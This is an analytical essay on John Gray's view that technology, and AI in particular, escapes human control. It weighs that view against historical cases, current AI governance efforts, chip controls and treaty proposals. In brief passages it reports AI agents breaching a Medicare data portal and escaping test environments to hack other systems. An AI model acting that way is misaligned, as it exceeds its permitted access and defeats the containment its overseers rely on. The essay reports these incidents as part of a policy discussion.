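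Small wars can also grow. *Escalation dynamics and the severity of wars* (Clauset, Walter and colleagues, 2025) studied yearly battle deaths from 1946 to 2008 and found that a war's toll was about as likely to rise tenfold from one year to the next as to fall by the same factor. Very large civil wars tended to calm down, but wars between states remained at risk of escalating further. The conflict in eastern Ukraine, Pinker's example of a small war in 2015, became part of a war that has killed hundreds of thousands of soldiers since 2022.

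In his reply to Taleb, Pinker accepts that war may have become less likely while the worst imaginable war has become more destructive. That is close to the premise Gray's argument requires. If, to use invented numbers, the chance of a great war in a century fell from 40% to 20%, but the death toll of such a war rose from 50 million to 500 million, the expected number of deaths would rise from 20 million to 100 million, even though people had become more peaceful. Nobody knows the real numbers, and Pinker doubts that anyone can combine the two risks into a single figure.

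### Cars and other surprises

Gray's argument from unforeseen effects holds even if no one behaves badly. He writes that someone may have invented the car to make moving about easier, but that cars soon came to express yearnings for freedom, sex and even sudden death. He supports the example with a calculation by Ivan Illich, an Austrian-born priest and critic of industrial society.

Illich (1973) estimated in *Energy and Equity* that a typical American man devoted 1,600 hours a year to his car and travelled 7,500 miles, or about 4.7 miles an hour. The hours include driving, sitting in traffic, parking, and working to pay for the car, petrol, insurance, taxes and fines. They leave out time in hospitals, traffic courts and garages. If he averaged 25 miles an hour on the road, driving would take 300 of the 1,600 hours, so doubling the car's speed would raise his overall speed to just 5.2 miles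 an hour.

The comparison with walking is a little unfair. At 3.5 miles an hour, walking 7,500 miles would take more than 2,100 hours, or nearly six hours a day, so the car still saves over 500 hours. The result also depends on wages, since a well-paid driver earns the cost of a car more quickly. A buyer can also add up the payments in advance, so a high cost is not necessarily unforeseen.

Illich's explanation of why people travel so far supports Gray's claim better than the calculation does. Illich writes that vehicles "create remoteness which they alone can shrink". Once most people drive, shops, schools and hospitals move further apart, until people without cars can hardly manage. He calls this a "radical monopoly". Nobody who bought an early Ford chose that result or could have prevented it alone. But Illich, like Joy, drew a different practical conclusion from Gray's. He wanted communities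 to democratically set a low speed limit, about the speed of a bicycle.

People can sometimes control an effect they failed to foresee. Chemists developed chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) around 1930 as a safe replacement for the toxic gases in refrigerators, and scientists did not warn until 1974 that CFCs could destroy the ozone layer. Governments agreed to limit CFCs in the Montreal Protocol of 1987. Every member of the United Nations has since joined the treaty, and countries have phased out about 99% of the ozone-depleting substances it covers. Some factories in China secretly went on using one of the banned gases in the 2010s, but emissions fell again after scientists traced them.

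CFCs were easier to control than cars because few companies made them and substitutes were available. The British scholar David Collingridge described the general difficulty in 1980. While a technology is new, people can change it easily but do not know what needs changing, and by the time they know, changing it is expensive. This dilemma makes control difficult but not impossible, and a government can ease it by watching for harm early and avoiding choices that are expensive to reverse.

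### Ellul and Winner

Gray's argument resembles an older one about autonomous technology. From the 1950s the French sociologist Jacques Ellul argued that "technique", his word for efficient methods of every kind, followed its own logic and displaced whatever was less efficient. The Convivial Society's *The Human-Built World Is Not Built For Humans* quotes a similar argument that work, television and schooling have already adapted people to technique, so they cannot master it "with any independence". The American political theorist Langdon Winner, in *Autonomous Technology* (1977), describes a related process he calls "reverse adaptation", in which people adjust their aims to suit the means they have, as when a school teaches only what its tests can measure.

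Ellul and Winner are mainly concerned with modern technological societies, while Gray traces technology back to the beginnings of life. Winner is also more hopeful about politics than Gray. He compares technologies to legislation, because a motorway or a power grid can govern how people live for decades, and he wants citizens to debate them as they would debate laws. Gray sometimes sounds like a technological determinist, who thinks technology develops by its own momentum and shapes society whatever people intend, though his examples of the Holocaust and the gulag depend on what Hitler, Stalin and Mao intended.

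Gray argues both that people use new tools for purposes that never change and that these tools change people's lives in ways nobody can predict. The two arguments are in tension, though they could both be true if basic passions stay the same while habits and institutions change. But if nobody can foresee what a technology will do to human life, neither can Gray, and he has less reason to be certain that human frailty will prevail.

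## Gray on artificial intelligence and the attempts to govern it

Gray has developed his views on artificial intelligence (AI) largely in book reviews. In the New Statesman he reviewed *Homo Deus* (2016), in which the Israeli historian Yuval Noah Harari predicted that humankind would turn itself into a kind of god through genetic engineering, implants and intelligent software. Harari wrote that "humanity as a collective" would do this, and Gray replied that no such collective exists. When Harari wrote that "we need to manipulate human biochemistry" to make people happier, Gray asked who "we" were and suggested, not very seriously, an elite of benevolent scientists.

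Gray expected governments and powerful companies to create any post-human species, and criminal cartels, terrorists and religious cults to get hold of these species later. Harari had said that nobody could slow technical change because nobody knew where the brakes were. Gray thought that even if somebody found the brakes and slowed it for a while, competition would soon lead a rival to speed it up again.

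Few writers have replied to Gray directly on AI. One who did, the literary scholar Alan Jacobs, agreed with Gray's review of Harari on a blog at The New Atlantis. He compared the review with C. S. Lewis's *The Abolition of Man*, in which a few "Conditioners" gain the power to remake everyone else, and credited Gray with asking what would happen if the controllers disagreed. Gray's book on freedom, *The Soul of the Marionette* (2015), also discusses AI, and its reviewers mostly reported his position. Flavorwire's *Will Our Robot Overlords Be Freer Than Us?* took him to mean that AI is more or less inevitable because people cannot help themselves. The case against Gray therefore has to come mainly from people who were not writing about him.

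### Why Gray expected no pause

In March 2023 Elon Musk and more than a thousand others signed an open letter asking AI companies to pause training of systems more powerful than OpenAI's GPT-4 for at least six months. In *The human era is ending*, an August review of James Barrat's *Our Final Invention*, Gray (2023) wrote that there was no chance of any pause, because commercial competition and geopolitical rivalry would drive companies and armed forces to continue. He was right that there would be no pause. No leading company announced one, and Musk had launched his own AI company in July.

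Gray took the history of the idea from the British mathematician I. J. Good, a codebreaker in the Second World War. Good argued in 1965 that a machine cleverer than any human would also be better at designing machines, so each generation could build a more capable one. He thought human survival depended on building the first such machine early. By 1998 he suspected that "survival" should read "extinction", and he blamed international competition for making the outcome unavoidable.

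Gray also wrote that there is no "species-wide agent" that could guide AI. This is true, but his point about rivalry better explains why the pause failed. In 2023 a handful of companies, most of them American, could train the most advanced systems, and the United States government could have tried to stop them by law. It did not want to, partly because it feared China.

### What AI adds to the older claim

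In Gray's earlier example of the car, the surprises came from how people used it. An AI system can also act in ways its makers did not intend. Gray follows Barrat in noting that the designers of ChatGPT had not planned many of its skills, and he calls AI a creation of human reason that is "beyond human understanding". That is too strong, because engineers know how they train these systems and can test what they do, though they often cannot explain why a system gave a particular answer.

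In *Taming AI*, a lecture at Gresham College in London, the computer scientist Jones (2026) said that software can produce approximate explanations of a model's decisions, but that a system may give a plausible reason and still behave in ways nobody intended. At least once, OpenAI has failed to control one of its agents, which are programs that carry out tasks on their own. In June 2026 the agent breached a data portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurer, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026).

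In *AI will dissolve civilisation as we know it*, published in April 2026, Gray says the real danger is "a pantheon of contending gods", meaning AI systems that serve hostile states. He does not expect a single super-intelligence to rule the world, and thinks this fear, like the matching hope, is left over from belief in one God. These rival systems might start a nuclear war too quickly for anyone to intervene. In 1983 the Soviet officer Stanislav Petrov judged that a warning of American missiles was false, and Gray doubts that people will have the chance to do the same when machines run the exchange. He thinks such a war would kill billions but would probably destroy the machines before it destroyed humanity, since data centres need electricity and fresh water.

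If Gray is right about the rivals, perfecting or switching off one machine would not make the world safe. But his view also gives more reason for hope than he admits. Nobody could bargain with an all-powerful machine that was indifferent to humans, but hostile states have bargained over weapons many times, and the nuclear and chemical treaties have partly succeeded.

In the April essay, Gray also asks what controlling AI would be for. The essay reviews *The Infinity Machine*, Sebastian Mallaby's book about Demis Hassabis, the British co-founder of DeepMind, which Google now owns. DeepMind's founders hoped that artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that matches or exceeds humans at most intellectual tasks, would solve problems too complex for human brains. Gray objects that what counts as a problem is a value judgement. Some people see a rising divorce rate as family breakdown and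 others as women's freedom, and no amount of intelligence will settle which it is. This is a good answer to anyone who expects AGI to replace politics, but it matters less for preventing disasters, because people who disagree about divorce or assisted dying can still agree that they do not want a machine to start a war.

### Whether a country can opt out

In the Barrat review, Gray conceded that some societies might opt out of AI and that others might manage to use it mainly for purposes they judged good, though his wording elsewhere seems to exclude this. He sounded much less accommodating in October 2025, when he reviewed *Against the Machine* by Paul Kingsnorth, who farms in the west of Ireland and hopes for a life after technological civilisation. Gray answered that isolation does not protect smallholders or countries. Tibet stood apart from the modern world, and China invaded it in 1950.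 After American warships pressed Japan to open its ports in 1853, the country industrialised so fast that it destroyed a Russian fleet in 1905.

Both examples concern countries that faced modern armies without having one of their own. They suggest that a state would take a serious risk by keeping AI out of its armed forces while its enemies adopted it, but they have little bearing on civilian uses. For example, European Union law has banned systems that infer workers' emotions since February 2025, with exceptions for medical and safety purposes, and the ban has not weakened any member state's defences.

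Gray accepts in the same review that technology could help people adapt to a warmer climate, by protecting coasts and producing food on less land. But he says this "presupposes peace", and he thinks states are more likely to use new technology in war, as the United States did when it seeded clouds over Vietnam to lengthen the monsoon. By April 2026 he was applying the same reasoning to AI research, writing that "global bans are unenforceable". The United States or the EU might prohibit some of this research or regulate it out of existence, but he expected China and a growing number of other countries to continue.

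### Gray's praise for Hassabis

Hassabis did not sign the 2023 letter, and Gray thinks he was right. He admires Hassabis for understanding the dangers of AI without pretending that anyone can halt it, and finds "more dignity in being a player" than in trying to leave the game.

Hassabis is a slightly awkward example for Gray's argument, because he evidently hopes for more coordination than Gray considers possible. In May 2023 he signed a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. He has also proposed an international body to coordinate the last steps towards AGI, though Gray reports that he admitted the results could be grave if even one or two companies or countries refused to take part.

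The praise does not follow from the premise either. Even if no one can stop the AI race, a scientist may have good reasons not to join it, and every strong new competitor gives the others another reason to hurry. Gray ends the essay by asking whether "we" can learn to coexist with AI, just after denying that there is a "we" that could halt it. On a generous reading, he means that many separate groups will have to cope as best they can, which is also what he recommends in politics.

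### AI in war and beyond recall

The essay appeared in a year that provided evidence for Gray's view that people use new powers for old purposes. The United States and Israel went to war with Iran on 28 February 2026. Maven, a targeting system from the American software company Palantir, helped American forces strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours, according to Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026). One strike killed about 120 children at a school in Minab. Press reports citing American officials blamed outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and too much reliance on AI. Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, and the Pentagon had not released its findings by late November, so the role of AI in that strike is uncertain.

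Gray mentions the quarrel between the American government and Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models. Anthropic had asked for assurances that the armed forces would not use Claude for autonomous weapons or for mass surveillance of Americans. The government refused any such restriction, and the Pentagon designated the company a supply-chain risk. *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, reports that an appeals court upheld the designation in September, a month after a court in California found that a parallel designation was unconstitutional retaliation for the company's speech.

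Anthropic could not dictate how its own government would use its invention, which supports Gray's belief that inventors do not control what they invent. But the case also counts against him, because the government had power over the technology. It could put severe pressure on one of the leading AI companies, and it used that power to resist limits, so the obstacle to control was the government's aims rather than a lack of power.

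Chinese models come closer to being outside anyone's control. Their developers publish the weights, the numbers a model learns in training, so anyone with suitable computers can run a copy, and no government can recall every copy. American firms including Airbnb and DoorDash have adopted such models because they are cheap and easy to adapt, according to The Record's *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke from House chairmen* (2026). The two Republican chairmen want to keep the models out of federal contract work and warn that removing them later would take years. Gray described this spread of knowledge in 2002, and using downloaded weights takes less skill than following a recipe for a virus.

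### Voluntary pledges and binding laws

American policy has so far relied mostly on the companies' consent. In August 2026 the White House completed a voluntary framework for testing the most advanced models, but had not published it by the following month, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). At the end of September President Donald Trump and six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, signed an accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight, Mascellino (2026) reports in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*.

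The accord had no deadlines until December. Stan's *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (2026) reports that the companies have now agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December, and to have minimum standards for their technical controls a month later. The pledges remain voluntary, and there is no deadline for the auditors to finish. The government's own testers may not be fully independent either. PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) said in November that staff at the Commerce Department's AI safety centre were reporting informally to the White House.

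Critics of this approach want binding rules. In a September letter to the Senate, the campaign group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) and its allies asked for mandatory standards set by government and for independent audits. Senator Bernie Sanders wanted to ban superintelligence, but Stanciuc (2026) found no timetable for a vote on any of the Senate's proposals.

By early December, Congress had three serious AI bills before it and had passed none. According to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), all three would let the government block dangerous models. The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would go furthest, placing government evaluators inside AI companies and letting a federal agency limit how fast the capabilities of new models grow. Such a limit could amount to the pause Gray ruled out, though only in one country. Most of the act would take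 effect 18 months after passage, which is a long time given how fast AI is developing.

Europe already has binding rules. Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has been able to evaluate general-purpose models, restrict their sale, and fine providers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported on 4 December that the Commission planned formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic, both of which had disclosed that their agents had escaped test environments and hacked other systems. The law reaches both American companies because they want European customers. Some lawyers think a research exemption means it doesn't cover the companies' internal testing.

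None of this refutes Gray, who expected that America or Europe might restrict research. But it shows how much he concedes with the phrase "regulate them out of existence". If the countries that can restrict AI are also home to most of the leading AI companies, their laws would slow those companies and give the world time until others caught up.

### The supply of chips

How long a ban on training advanced models would last depends largely on hardware. Training one takes many thousands of specialised chips. The American company Nvidia designs most of them, TSMC in Taiwan manufactures nearly all the most advanced ones, and a single Dutch firm, ASML, makes the machines that print their finest circuits. Since 2022 the United States has used this concentration to restrict China's supply. Because few actors can obtain the hardware, training a leading model is more like enriching uranium than editing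 a virus, and a ban is more likely to last.

Smugglers weaken the restrictions. In December members of Congress questioned Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, about chips that reached China through a company called Megaspeed. Hashim and colleagues report that he said he had not known about it. Researchers also keep finding ways to train equally good models with less computing power, and running a finished model takes far fewer chips than training it. Chip controls can therefore delay the next advance more effectively than they can keep the latest one from spreading.

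### Choices, fire and a treaty

The economist Daron Acemoglu argues that people can shape AI, and that the industry has convinced itself and much of the press that they can't. In Prospect's *AI’s biggest secret* (2025) he lists four choices in developing AI: whether to aim for AGI or for tools that people use, whether to automate jobs or give workers new abilities, whether to build huge general models or specialised ones, and whether to treat AI as a contest between nations or cooperate. He thinks a small group of companies is making these choices in its own interest. His remedies include a tax on digital advertising, payment for the data used to train models, and an end to tax rules that favour machines over workers.

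Gray would ask who "we" are when Acemoglu writes that society is allowing this. For most of the list, the answer can be a parliament, which can change a tax code without the agreement of all humanity. The choice between general and specialised models looks harder than it did in 2025, because general models have improved so much that giving them up would mean losing more. Only the choice between competition and cooperation is one that no country can make alone, and Acemoglu says least about how to bring cooperation about.

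Jones compares AI to fire. After the Great Fire of 1666, Londoners kept using fire but rebuilt their city with safer materials and new regulations. He wants similar arrangements for AI, and points to driving licences, which require a skilled person at the wheel, and to the control rods that limit a nuclear reactor. He distinguishes systems with a narrow task, such as reading medical scans, which engineers can test and certify, from general-purpose models, which they can only contain and monitor. He fears that people will stop checking what the machines do.

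This is close to the coexistence Gray asks for, and it is more practical than anything he offers. But the comparison also supports Gray's argument. Humans learned to fireproof their cities, but they also dropped incendiary bombs on Tokyo in March 1945, killing around 100,000 people in one night. Building codes protect cities much better against accidental fires than against bombing.

In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute call for an international treaty to stop the development of superintelligence. They would put anyone with more than eight of the best chips of 2024 under international monitoring, and they want states to be ready to destroy a data centre that violated the ban. A milder statement from the Future of Life Institute in October 2025 called for a prohibition until there was strong public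 support for building superintelligence and broad scientific agreement that it would be safe.

These proposals need the United States and China to agree and then to press everyone else. In September 2026 Trump and the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, took a small step by agreeing to set up an AI safety channel (CBS News, *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*, 2026). Their governments were also to begin a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" by November (Berkowitz, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026). The American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said each side should be able to warn the other quickly of a serious incident, but EconoTimes noted in *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) that neither government had said publicly who would staff the channel or what would follow an alert. Such a channel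 is useful for warnings, but it does not limit either country's research.

### Whether saying so makes it so

Turner accused Gray of determinism over *Straw Dogs*, and the charge has practical importance for AI because companies use the same determinist argument. An essay at Seen & Unseen lists "If we don't do it, someone else will" among the standard lobbying tactics of big technology firms. In *The real risk of AI* (Engelsberg Ideas, 2026), the journalist Sarah O'Connor worries that people will stop trying to influence how automation affects their lives, although they still can.

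Whether such talk does harm depends on what the rivals want. Suppose, with invented numbers, that two states each value joint restraint at 4, racing alone at 3, racing together at 2, and holding back while the other races at 0. If a state thinks its rival will hold back with probability *p*, restraint is worth 4*p* and racing is worth 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*), or *p* + 2. Restraint is the better choice only when *p* is above two-thirds. At 80% confidence both states hold back, and at 50% both race, although each would prefer joint restraint. A respected writer who says restraint is hopeless could lower that confidence and so help bring about the result they predict.

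Now suppose that racing alone is worth 5, because the winner expects to dominate the other. Racing is then worth 3*p* + 2, which is more than 4*p* at any level of confidence. Each state races regardless of what it believes about its rival, so Gray's pessimism makes no difference. He writes as though governments are always in this position, and the history of the nuclear arms race gives him some reason to think so.

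But winning the AI race is worth less if the winner can't control what it has built. Gray says AI systems are fast passing the point where humans can understand or control them. A government that believed him would have less reason to try to win.
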